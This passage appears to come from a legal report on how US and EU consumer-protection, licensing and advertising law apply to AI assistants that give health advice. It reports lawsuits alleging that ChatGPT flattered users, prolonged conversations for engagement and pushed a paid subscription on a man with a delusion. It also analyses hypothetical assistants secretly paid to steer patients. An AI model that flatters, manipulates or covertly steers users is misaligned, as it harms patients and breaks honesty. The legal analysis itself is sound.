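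Filing separately lets attorneys general apply their own state's law. Mike Hilgers of Nebraska said he wanted a Nebraska jury to decide what harm Nebraskans had suffered (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). The states also have a recent successful precedent. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over children's safety on its social networks (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But counting Florida's case, nine state courts will now consider similar claims against OpenAI, and they may reach different conclusions.

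OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect but that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", and it pointed to parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It also said it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. These replies address the allegations about children but do little to address those about medical advice to adults. No court appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot's wrong health advice violates a state consumer protection act.

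### Practising medicine without a licence

State laws let only licensed professionals practise medicine, which generally means diagnosing people or treating their conditions. A plaintiff who uses these laws doesn't have to prove that the advice was an advertisement, that anyone paid for it or even that it was false. The difficulty is deciding when a chatbot is practising medicine rather than just providing information.

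Pennsylvania's May 2026 lawsuit against Character Technologies avoided most of that question. The state sued after an investigator found a character on Character.AI that presented itself as a psychiatrist, claimed a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false licence number. The state asked a court to stop the company's chatbots from unlawfully practising medicine. The company has said its characters are fictional and that disclaimers remind users of this.

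A state can challenge a false claim to hold a licence more easily than it can challenge advice, because it can check the claim against a register and a medical licence plainly matters to someone seeking treatment. Kentucky had sued the same company in January. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that other attorneys general would follow, partly because the law firm representing Kentucky had helped lead the litigation over opioids and social media.

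The private suits against OpenAI are more ambitious because they attack the advice itself:

- *Scott Winters.* The former Florida pastor, whose suit over a blood clot resembles the unpaid-error case, argues that ChatGPT crossed the line from information into unlicensed practice. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.
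- *David Rosenthal.* The Washington man alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that he was later hospitalised, and that he accuses OpenAI of violating California law.
- *The parents of a woman with epilepsy.* They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping their daughter alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

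A dosing schedule for one patient looks much more like medical practice than a general article about epilepsy drugs does. OpenAI's reply about replacing professionals describes the company's intent, and a court may care more about what ChatGPT did. Since January 2026, California has also barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

The plaintiffs still face two obstacles. Licensing laws usually leave enforcement to the state, so patients have to use the violation to support another kind of claim. California's Unfair Competition Law allows this because it treats almost any illegal business practice as unfair competition, but it won't compensate them for an injury. OpenAI can also invoke *Chiles*, the Supreme Court's decision on Colorado's counselling law. The decision doesn't settle these cases, because Colorado's law banned one viewpoint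 and requiring a licence is a different kind of restriction.

### Does any complaint allege paid steering?

Florida's complaint against OpenAI does not describe ChatGPT steering customers toward a third party's products. The state's Attorney General accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to agree with people and prolong conversations because this brings in training data and subscriptions. The closest example involves Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. ChatGPT told him that he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one immediately. If that account is accurate, ChatGPT was selling OpenAI's own product to someone with a delusion.

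Bernard and Hendrix describe a similar motive in the eight October suits, where the states present flattery and imitated emotion as ways to increase use and build dependence. They mention no sponsored recommendations. Winters also accuses OpenAI of putting engagement and profit ahead of safety, but that is different from alleging that someone paid for the advice he received.

These suits therefore help more with the unpaid-error case than with the other two. They test whether a provider is liable for how it promotes and designs an assistant that gives bad advice. If the states win, they will have shown that their consumer protection acts cover free assistants, which would also help someone suing over a hidden commission. But a court could rule for the states on every count without considering what an assistant must disclose about payment.

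Evidence of payment might still emerge. Florida quotes an OpenAI post from July 2025 that advertised using ChatGPT to "find specialists and schedule appointments". A state that asked in one of these cases how ChatGPT chooses the specialists could also ask for any contracts OpenAI has with them.

### State laws written for AI

Some states have passed laws about AI and health advice. These are clearer than the general consumer protection acts, but each covers only part of the problem.

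#### California's AB 489

Since January 1, 2026, AB 489 has applied California's existing bans on false medical titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also prohibits terms and phrases implying that advice is being "provided by a natural person in possession of the appropriate license". The ban covers advertising and the way the system works, so a provider can break it through a chatbot's answer or a slogan. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the boards that license health professionals can enforce the law.

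AB 489 is about who appears to be giving the advice. It doesn't require the advice to be accurate or the assistant's provider to disclose a commission. An assistant that said "As your doctor, I recommend this injection" would probably violate the law, but one that said "I'm an AI, and I recommend this injection" probably would not, even if the clinic was paying $500 for the booking.

#### Utah's HB 452

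Utah's 2025 law comes closest to addressing paid steering. A company may not use a mental health chatbot to advertise a specific product or service in a conversation unless the chatbot "clearly and conspicuously" identifies the advertisement. The chatbot must also disclose any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement to "promote, advertise, or recommend" the product.

A second rule forbids the company to use what someone has typed to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. The only exception is that the company may use it to decide whether to show an advertisement for the chatbot itself. The rule applies even to clearly labelled advertisements. If a user wrote that she couldn't sleep, the company could not use that message to select an advertisement for a sleep clinic.

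The law covers generative AI that holds conversations like those with a therapist, if the company presents it as able to treat or help manage mental health conditions or a reasonable person would believe that it can. This includes a service marketed as an AI therapist but leaves out most health advice, such as a general assistant's answer to a question about knees. A general assistant that regularly discusses a user's depression is harder to classify.

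Another gap is the exception in the advertising rules that lets a chatbot recommend seeing a licensed professional, including a specific one. The exception allows a chatbot to direct a person in distress to a nearby therapist. But a chatbot's provider that is paid by a therapy company might argue that the exception also covers its recommendations, and Utah would have to show that they were advertisements.

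#### Illinois's limits on AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois went further by barring anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless the services are "conducted by an individual who is a licensed professional". Licensed therapists can use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. They must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

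This law restricts the service whether or not anyone pays for a recommendation. It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that isn't presented as therapy. A provider could argue that its general assistant supplies only such material, but that would depend partly on how it advertised the assistant. The law doesn't cover physical medicine, so it doesn't apply to a commission from a stem-cell clinic.

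None of these three laws would require a general assistant to reveal that it was recommending a knee treatment for money. Utah's disclosure rule would if the state extended it from mental health to all health advice.

### Whether federal policy can override state law

The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws. The president's order of December 2025, which led to the FTC's 2026 proposal on steering, also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. One of the administration's theories is preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. It runs roughly like this:

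1. Section 5 forbids AI companies to deceive their users.
2. Some state laws would make companies alter truthful answers, for example to avoid unequal results for different groups.
3. An altered answer would deceive users, so a company couldn't obey both laws.
4. The state law must therefore give way.

Only Congress, or an agency that Congress has authorized to do so, can displace state law. A presidential order or a policy statement can't do so by itself. Section 5 of the FTC Act contains no clause that displaces state consumer law, and the two have operated together for decades. In 1979 a federal appeals court in New York rejected part of an FTC rule on trade schools that would have overridden state laws, because it found no sign that Congress had wanted such broad preemption.

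The theory also fits these health laws poorly. Utah requires a provider to add a true statement about who is paying. California forbids creating a false impression about a licence. A company can easily comply with both section 5 and either state law, and doing so would make its assistant less deceptive. Illinois's law is more restrictive, but it limits who may offer therapy and doesn't require a chatbot to make false statements. A First Amendment challenge seems a greater threat to it than preemption.

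The administration could argue instead that a state law burdens commerce between states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A provider would have to show more than the inconvenience of adjusting its assistant for users in Utah.

Congress could settle the matter with a preemption law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. When supporters tried again that autumn, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress in opposition, Bloomberg Government reports. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override burdensome state AI laws, but proposed letting states keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws.

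In October Kris Kobach, the attorney general of Kansas, said that Congress had received more than 150 AI bills and that the vast majority had not had a committee vote. Opsahl reports that Kobach called it "foolish" to wait for a national solution. Kobach is a Republican, as are the attorneys general in all but one of the eight states, so the president's opponents are not the only ones who object to federal inaction.

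If Congress passes something like the White House's proposal, Utah's advertising rule could be at risk, but Florida's consumer protection act would probably survive. An investigator with a choice should therefore base the main claim on a general consumer protection act and add a claim under the AI statute.

### The strongest state claim in each test case

In the *unproven-treatment case*, California offers the best route. Its Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general or a local prosecutor sue over a violation of the state's ban on for-profit medical referrals. They would not have to show that the injection doesn't work or that the assistant misled anyone. If the patient herself sued the provider, she would be more likely to recover the $500 the provider received than the whole $5,000, because private plaintiffs can't obtain damages under the Unfair Competition Law.

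The patient would also have a strong claim for deception, which in some states would be worth more to her. Florida measures a consumer's loss as the difference between the value of what the seller promised and the value of what she received. An injection that does nothing is worth little, so the patient could seek most of the $5,000. The refunds in the Georgia stem-cell case also came from state law.

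The *costlier-equivalent case* is the hardest for a deception law because everything the assistant says is true. Since February 2026, New York's attorney general has also been able to sue over abusive practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of someone's reasonable reliance on a company to act in their interests. That describes what happens to a patient who asks for the best treatment and gets the one that pays the provider $50 a month. The attorney general wouldn't need to identify a false statement or decide whether leaving out the $15 generic was a half-truth.

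The provider would reply that nobody can reasonably expect a free chatbot to act in their interests, but its own marketing could defeat that argument. A company that calls its product a healthcare ally, as OpenAI did in the title of its January report, invites people to rely on it. If the provider clearly disclosed the payment, reliance would be much harder to prove. Patients also can't sue under New York's provision themselves, and it is so new that nobody knows how courts will apply it to AI.

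The case would be simpler under Utah law if the patient's long-term condition were depression and the assistant counted as a mental health chatbot. The provider would then have to disclose its agreement with the telehealth company, and it could not use the patient's messages to choose the subscription as the product to advertise. Neither rule would apply if the condition were diabetes or high blood pressure.

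In the *unpaid-error case*, the best claim concerns the provider's marketing. If the provider promised reliable medical advice without evidence, a state can use the theory that Texas used against Pieces and Florida is using against OpenAI. This could bring penalties and better warnings, but perhaps no refund for the patient, since under Florida's measure of loss the provider's product was a free assistant, and the $5,000 went to a clinic that had no part in the advice.

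An unlicensed-practice claim would address the recommendation itself. It would be most plausible if the assistant asked about the patient's symptoms, concluded that she had arthritis and told her to have the injection. A general answer about arthritis treatments would be much harder to call medical practice, even if it contained the same mistake. Until a court decides one of the pending suits, the patient's safer course is probably a negligence claim. She would have to prove that the provider owed her a duty of care and that a careful company would have prevented the error.

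## Applying EU consumer and health advertising rules

In the European Union, authorities can stop a misleading practice without proving that the company intended it or that anyone lost money. The main rules are in the EU's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). They apply to any company that targets EU consumers, even from abroad, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive. EU rules on particular products, such as medicines and foods, take priority where they conflict with the directive.

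OpenAI generally refuses health advertising outside the United States, so Europeans shouldn't see a clinic's advertisement below a ChatGPT answer. For now, the directive matters more for hidden payments and for bad advice that nobody paid for.

### When an answer is a commercial practice

The directive applies only to commercial practices, so it covers an assistant's answer only if the answer is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. Services count as products, and anyone who acts on a trader's behalf is also a trader. An assistant's provider may therefore engage in two commercial practices at once, by supplying the assistant and, if a clinic pays it for bookings, by promoting the clinic's injections.

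The rules can apply even if the assistant is free. In 2021 Italy's highest administrative court upheld a finding that Facebook had misled people by calling its service free without making clear that it profited from their data.

A provider might compare itself to a newspaper and cite *RLvS* (2013), a judgment of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. A free newspaper in Stuttgart had printed two sponsored articles. It marked them "sponsored by" instead of using the German word for "advertisement", which the state's press law required, and a competitor sued. The Court held that the publisher had not engaged in a commercial practice of its own, because the articles promoted other companies' products and were unlikely to affect whether readers picked up the newspaper. The Court left Germany free to enforce its stricter press law.

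*RLvS* is probably a weak defence for a provider that takes commissions. The Court accepted that a company acting on a trader's behalf can be liable alongside that trader. A provider that earns $500 from each booking and whose model writes the recommendation looks more like the clinic's sales agent than a newspaper. A provider that displays a labelled advertisement at a fixed price has a better argument, though the clinic would still be responsible for the claims in the advertisement.

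Unpaid answers are harder to classify. Nobody is promoting the injection, so an authority would have to treat the answer as part of supplying the assistant. *UPC Magyarország* (2015) gives that argument some support. A Hungarian cable company had told one customer the wrong end date for a billing period, so he paid two companies for the same few days. The Court held that a wrong statement to a single customer can be a misleading practice, even if it was unintentional and the customer could have found the right answer himself. But the cable company's mistake concerned its own service, and it is an open question whether the same reasoning covers an assistant's mistake about another company's injection.

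### Misleading answers and silence about payment

Under the directive's general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort consumers' decisions. Professional diligence is the skill and care consumers can reasonably expect of a trader in that field. For an assistant's provider, it might include checking how often the model recommends treatments that lack evidence and correcting known errors.

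A trader's diligence is no defence if its commercial practice is misleading. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised that certain hotels were available only through it on particular dates. The hotels had agreed to this in their contracts but broke the agreement. The Court held that the claim could be unfair even though the agency had been careful. A provider that trained its model carefully could likewise be liable for a misleading recommendation if the recommendation counts as a commercial practice.

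A statement can mislead even if every fact in it is correct, when its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and change a decision. The deception must concern a point on the directive's list, which includes the results to expect from a product, its price, whether the consumer needs a service, and "the motives for the commercial practice". The last point fits paid steering especially well. A provider that presents its advice as impartial when a commission determines the recommendation misleads people about its motives, even if the recommended treatment is excellent.

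A trader also must not mislead by leaving out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or by failing to identify a commercial purpose that isn't apparent from the context. This covers the undisclosed $50 a month in the costlier-equivalent case.

It is less clear whether the provider must mention the $15 generic. The directive lists what a trader must include in an offer detailed enough for someone to buy, such as the main characteristics, the trader's identity and the full price, but cheaper alternatives are not on the list. A patients' organisation could fall back on the general rule and argue that someone who asks for treatment options needs to know about a much cheaper equivalent. The provider would answer that traders don't ordinarily have to advertise their competitors. That argument would fail if the assistant claimed nothing cheaper was available, because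 the directive bans giving inaccurate information about the market to induce people to buy on worse terms.

The European Union describes the average consumer in the directive's preamble as reasonably well informed, observant and cautious, and explains that this isn't a statistical test. A national court can therefore decide how a typical user would understand an assistant's answer without commissioning a survey, though an American court might want one if the claim is only implied.

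Judges assess a practice from the viewpoint of an average member of a vulnerable group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's decisions and the trader could have foreseen this. The group must be identifiable and especially vulnerable through illness, age or credulity. An assistant's provider would struggle to argue that it could not foresee the vulnerability of a user who has just typed that she is 70 and can't sleep because of pain. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court added that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's judgment, but someone has to show that they did so in the particular circumstances. The experiment in which labels made little difference to what people chose could be useful evidence here.

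### Making the provider prove its claims

Under Article 12 of the directive, a court or authority can require a trader to produce evidence that its factual claims are accurate. If the trader doesn't, or the evidence is too weak, the court may treat the claims as inaccurate. If an assistant called an injection "clinically shown to rebuild cartilage", a court or authority could require its provider to produce the trials. In the United States, by contrast, the FTC has to show that the advertiser lacked adequate evidence.

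The American rule is stricter about timing, because Article 12 concerns only whether the claim is accurate. A European clinic could therefore rely on a trial it found after receiving the authority's letter. The power to demand evidence is also discretionary, because the court must consider the trader's legitimate interests and whether the demand is appropriate in the case.

### The blacklist

An annex to the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* lists practices that are always unfair. An authority that relies on this blacklist doesn't have to show that the practice was likely to change anyone's decision. Four entries are particularly relevant to health advice:

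| Entry | What it bans | How well it fits an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Promoting a product in editorial content without making clear that a trader paid for it | Well, if a generated answer counts as editorial content in the media |
| 11a | Giving search results without clearly disclosing advertisements or payments for a higher ranking | Well when the assistant searches and compares, less clearly when it names one treatment |
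| 17 | Falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness | Well for "rebuilds cartilage", poorly for "may ease the pain" |
| 22 | Falsely creating the impression that a trader isn't acting as a business | Only if the assistant disguises or denies its commercial role |

The Court interpreted entry 11 in *Peek & Cloppenburg* (2021). The fashion magazine *Grazia* had published a double-page invitation to a shopping night at a clothing retailer, which shared the costs and supplied photographs for the article. The Court held that payment can be anything of economic value, including free use of photographs, if it has a definite link to the publication. A clinic that gave an AI company free patient data in return for favourable recommendations would therefore be paying for them.

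Entry 11 is easier to use against the clinic than against the assistant's provider, because *RLvS* also held that this entry does not itself make newspaper publishers responsible for policing their advertisers. Entry 11a, by contrast, applies to whoever provides the search results, and the directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology is used. When the EU added the entry in 2019, it explained in the amendment's preamble that a higher commission can be an indirect payment for ranking, but a standard fee that every seller pays is not, unless its purpose is to buy prominence. An investigator therefore needs to know what other telehealth companies pay. If they all pay $50 a month and none gets more prominence for it, entry 11a probably doesn't apply, though failing to disclose the fee may still be a misleading omission.

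A related rule requires companies that let people search for products from different traders to publish the main criteria for ranking the results and their relative importance. It exempts search engines, which have a similar duty under another EU regulation.

Entry 17 works best with Article 12. The entry covers only false claims, and falsity is hard to prove if nobody has properly tested the injection. Under Article 12, however, a court can demand evidence from the clinic and may treat the claim as inaccurate if the clinic can't support it. The word "cure" is another obstacle, because a provider could argue that relieving pain isn't curing arthritis. The authority would then do better to rely on the ordinary ban on misleading people about a treatment's results.

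### Advertising medicines

The rules on medicines can forbid a recommendation even if it is accurate and openly sponsored. Directive 2001/83/EC bans all advertising of unauthorised medicines and any advertising of prescription medicines to the public. Advertisements for other medicines must be recognisable as advertisements. They must not suggest that seeing a doctor is unnecessary, for instance by offering a diagnosis, or that the medicine works as well as or better than another treatment. A personal recommendation from an assistant could easily suggest both.

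EU negotiators agreed on a replacement for the medicines directive in December 2025. Member states get time to write any new directive into national law, so an investigator should start with the existing national rules and check whether they have changed.

In EU medicines law, advertising means any inducement designed to promote the prescription, sale or use of medicines. In *Damgaard* (2009), a Danish journalist had written on his website that a rosehip powder relieved joint pain and that people could buy it in Sweden and Norway. Denmark had refused to authorise the powder as a medicine. He said he was independent of the manufacturer, but the Court held that even a fully independent person's information can be advertising if its purpose is promotional. It left the Danish judges to decide his purpose. It also rejected the argument that freedom of expression protected him from the rules, because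 EU law gives governments considerable room to restrict commercial speech to protect public health.

Under *Damgaard*, not every wrong answer is advertising. An assistant that names a drug because its training data often mentioned it has no obvious promotional purpose, while a commission is strong evidence of one. The directive also exempts correspondence needed to answer a specific question about a particular medicine. A reply to a question about the side effects of a named drug fits this exemption, but a reply to a question about what to take for high blood pressure probably doesn't.

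A promotion may count as advertising for medicines even if it does not name one. In *EUROAPTIEKA* (2022), a Latvian pharmacy chain had offered 15% off non-prescription medicines to customers who bought at least three products. The Court held that such an offer can be advertising for medicines because it encourages people to buy them, whichever ones they choose. In *Apothekerkammer Nordrhein* (2025), the Court decided that a mail-order pharmacy's discounts on prescription medicines were not advertising for medicines, because a patient who already has a prescription is only choosing which pharmacy to use.

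The second judgment is weak support for a telehealth company's subscription if the patient doesn't have a prescription yet, because the subscription then promotes the treatment as well as the place to get it. In March 2025, a higher regional court in Frankfurt barred a web portal from advertising treatment with medical cannabis, which needs a prescription in Germany, even though the portal only put patients in touch with doctors. The decision was open to appeal. The court also objected to the doctors paying the portal a share of their fees, because German professional rules prohibit paying for patient referrals. An AI assistant that earned a commission from the same doctors would raise both problems.

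### Foods, devices and operations

Under Regulation 1924/2006, advertisers of food supplements may make only the health claims that the EU has authorised. They may say that vitamin C contributes to the normal formation of collagen for cartilage, but not that it treats arthritis, because EU food law prohibits claims that a food prevents, treats or cures a disease. The regulation also bans claims that cite an individual doctor's recommendation or promise a rate or amount of weight loss.

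The EU rule is stricter than American law. One good trial may be enough to support a claim in the US, but a European company with the same trial has to apply for authorisation first. The rule is also hard to apply to generated text. Advertisers have some freedom to reword an authorised claim, but if a model changes "normal formation of collagen" to "helps sore knees", it has made a different claim. The regulation covers commercial communications, so it should apply to a paid recommendation but probably not to an unpaid answer about diet.

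Some knee treatments, such as many hyaluronic acid injections, are medical devices in the EU. Regulation 2017/745 forbids advertising that claims effects a device doesn't have, suggests uses beyond its stated purpose, or fails to mention a likely risk. The regulation can also apply to the assistant itself, because software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosis or treatment, and promotional material is evidence of that intent. A provider that advertises its assistant as able to diagnose arthritis may need clinical evidence before it can sell the assistant.

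The consumer directive doesn't override national health and safety rules, so national law fills some of the remaining gaps. In a case brought by a consumer organisation, Landgericht Hamburg (2025), a regional court, ordered a cosmetic clinic to stop using certain before-and-after pictures to advertise eyelid surgery that patients didn't medically need. Each further violation could cost the clinic up to €250,000. It was a default judgment, so the court heard no argument from the clinic, but it shows that a German clinic can break the law by advertising with such pictures even when nobody has claimed they are fake.

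### What the Digital Services Act and the AI Act add

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to label each advertisement, name the advertiser and give the main reasons the user is seeing it. It also bars them from using profiles based on health data to target advertisements. These rules would be valuable in assistants, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the DSA's rules on design and targeting bind only online platforms. A platform stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. An assistant that answers one person in private doesn't obviously do that, though a feature for publishing conversations might.

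An assistant that searches the web may count as a search engine under the Digital Services Act. If it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the Commission can designate it as a very large one. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search function in 2025. After designation, the company has to assess and reduce risks, including risks to public health, and keep a public archive of its advertisements. The Commission's list of designated services shows whether these duties apply to a particular assistant.

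Providers outside the DSA still have to identify advertising. The EU's 2000 E-Commerce Directive requires online services to make commercial communications, and the businesses behind them, clearly identifiable. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats this information as material, so leaving it out can be a misleading omission. EU data protection law generally requires explicit consent before a company uses someone's health data for advertising.

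The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban isn't meant to cover ordinary lawful advertising, but it might cover an assistant secretly instructed to persuade patients to buy an unproven injection and to hide that it is doing so. A patient could lose $5,000 and put off better care. Overspending by $235 a month on a treatment that works is less clearly significant harm.

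Providers must also make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, but the AI Act doesn't require them to disclose who pays for its recommendations. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay matters for assistants that are medical devices, many of which will be high-risk, but it doesn't affect the ban on manipulation.

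### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the directive's rules and its blacklist of banned practices, and add new rules for digital services. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text. The regulation would apply twelve months after it entered into force.

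Article 26 comes closest to the two paid test cases. It covers software that can take legally binding actions for a consumer, such as making a contract. If the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest, the software must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has told it to act alone. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), by lawyers at William Fry, describes this as a duty of loyalty in the form of a product specification. Under this rule, an agent funded by commissions would have to ask the consumer before booking each treatment, while one funded by subscriptions could book without asking.

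An assistant that booked the stem-cell injection would therefore have to disclose the clinic's $500 payment first. One that only recommended the clinic and left the patient to call might not fall under Article 26. That would be odd, because the recommendation is the main influence on the patient's choice in both cases. The general rules against misleading people would still apply.

The proposal would also help by extending the ban on targeting advertisements with health data to traders that aren't online platforms, which would include assistants, and by widening the definition of vulnerability. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the wider definition in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, because vulnerability can result from someone's circumstances and not only from age or disability. They think further study is needed on whether the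 proposal protects consumers well enough from AI agents. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission dropped a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerability, although its own impact assessment had favoured one.

Enforcement would also change. The Commission could investigate some large cross-border cases itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Under current law, national authorities handle such cases together, and the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

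### Enforcement so far

Italy has gone furthest in applying consumer law to what assistants say. On April 30 the Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed investigations into DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several companies' chatbots. The authority had suspected all three of not warning people clearly enough about hallucinations. According to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, the authority considered this information essential to an informed "transactional decision", the directive's term for a choice such as whether to buy something.

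Italy's antitrust authority was concerned with the choice to use the assistant rather than to buy a treatment. According to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*, it thought the missing information mattered most in areas such as health, finance and law, where relying too heavily on an answer could do direct harm. It didn't need to find a sponsor, or a patient who had followed bad advice.

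DeepSeek argued that no developer knows how to eliminate hallucinations. According to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, the company said it met its duty of diligence by improving its training data and letting its models consult outside sources. The companies agreed to put permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window and to give clearer information before people register or pay. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing errors. The authority accepted these commitments without ruling on DeepSeek's defence or finding that anyone had broken the law, but it can reopen the cases if the companies don't comply.

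Like other general warnings, these would do little for the patient with the bad knee, and even less in the case of the costlier equivalent. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that regulators rely too much on accuracy as a measure of safety, because a more accurate system can attract more uncritical trust. A sponsor benefits from that trust if the assistant is right about everything except which treatment is the best value.

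German courts have considered false AI answers in cases brought by businesses. In September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected an application by plastic surgeons over Google's AI-written search summary about penis enlargement surgery. PPC Land reports that the judges found the summary as a whole "ultimately not false". But they thought an objectively wrong summary might unlawfully obstruct the surgeons' business. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* notes that the surgeons sued under competition law, based partly on the concern that people who read the summary no longer visit the original websites. Patients who act on a wrong summary would need to bring a different claim.

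In May 2026 a Munich court went further and held Google liable for summaries that linked a publishing house to dubious business practices, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. Neither case involved payment for a recommendation, but the Munich judgment makes it harder for a provider to argue in Germany that nobody is responsible for its model's output.

### The test cases in Europe

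In the *unproven-treatment case*, the provider promotes the injection for a commission and misleads the patient about the results to expect. A court can require the provider to produce evidence for its claims, and none exists. Hiding the commission is a separate violation. The provider may also be advertising an unauthorised medicine. EU law treats cells as medicines if a clinic has substantially processed them or uses them for a function other than their original one, with a narrow exception for hospitals. If the injection counts as a medicine under this rule, no disclosure or disclaimer would make the recommendation legal. The patient should also be able to get compensation or, where appropriate, end the contract, though the details depend on national law.

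EU law differs most from US law in the *costlier-equivalent case*. If the assistant is paid to recommend a named prescription drug, the recommendation is illegal even if it is true, discloses the $50 and mentions the $15 generic. An American provider that disclosed all this would probably be safe under the FTC Act. If the assistant promotes only the telehealth service, the result under EU law depends on whether a court treats promoting the subscription as advertising the medicine. If the court does not, a provider that clearly discloses the payment may be able to leave out the generic.

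In the *unpaid-error case*, European authorities can begin a case more easily than the FTC can. Italy obtained changes from three companies without having to identify a false advertising claim, and *UPC Magyarország* suggests that one mistake can be a violation if the answer counts as a commercial practice. It is much less certain that the patient would get her money back from the assistant's provider.

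She might have a product liability claim if the advice injured her, but here too there is a precedent about a publisher. In *KRONE* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a painful skin reaction. The Court held that wrong advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product. A new EU directive treats software as a product if it reaches the market after December 9, 2026, but its preamble excludes information as such. Courts will have to decide whether an assistant's bad advice is a defect in the software or just information, like the newspaper's. Even if the patient wins that argument, she could claim for the harm to her knee but probably not for the $5,000, because the directive covers injuries but not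 purely financial losses.

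## Proving the case when every conversation differs

An investigator can get a copy of a suspect magazine advertisement by buying the magazine, but an AI assistant writes a new answer for each user, usually in private, and may answer differently if the same user asks again. A patient's screenshot proves what one person read on one day, but it doesn't show whether 10,000 other people read something similar or whether a sponsor influenced the answer.

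Courts have met this problem with salespeople. California sued Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon over the marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant that left some women in permanent pain, and a trial judge imposed nearly $344 million in penalties. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the California Court of Appeal upheld most of the penalties but struck out about $42 million for sales visits, meals with doctors and health fairs, because the state had not proved what the salespeople said there. Ethicon had trained its staff to deliver uniform messages, but the judges thought this revealed little about any particular conversation. They upheld the penalties for printed and online material because the trial judge had listed in a 23-page appendix how each item misled.

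A provider could make the same argument about its system prompt, since an instruction to favour a clinic doesn't prove that the model followed it in a given conversation. In the flight experiments, some models followed their instructions far more often than others. But conversations with an assistant usually leave a transcript, unlike a chat over lunch.

### Securing the records

The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that it can use before suing anyone, and state attorneys general have similar powers. A patient generally has to sue first. In either case the first letter should tell the provider to preserve its records, because providers routinely delete old conversations and replace models. The demand itself should cover:

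- a random sample of conversations about the treatment, with everything the model received, including web pages and results from outside tools
- every version of the system prompt, with the dates of its use
- the model version that wrote each answer, and a working copy of it if one survives
- training objectives, including instructions to the people who rated answers and any tests that compared versions of the model by revenue
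- contracts and payment records, including those between the seller and any intermediary

Results from outside tools are easy to overlook, but a commission could influence an assistant's answer through such a tool without appearing in the system prompt, and the assistant's provider might not know about it. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined public servers that supply AI agents with services such as shopping searches. Only 0.57% of the 101,363 servers the researchers could open showed evidence of advertising. But of the 6,499 advertisements they returned, only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and about two thirds of the links hid their destination. The study did not examine what models then told users.

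The provider will probably object that health conversations are private. OpenAI raised privacy objections when news publishers suing it for copyright infringement asked for ChatGPT logs. A federal magistrate judge still ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. A health investigation would need far fewer conversations, provided the investigator, not the company, controls how they are selected.

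### Testing with and without the sponsor

Investigators can also pose as users. According to Fortune (2026), New Mexico's attorney general built a case against Meta with a team that posed as children on social media and documented the sexual solicitations they received and how Meta responded. Investigators can use test accounts to see how a product behaves and the logs to see what real patients read.

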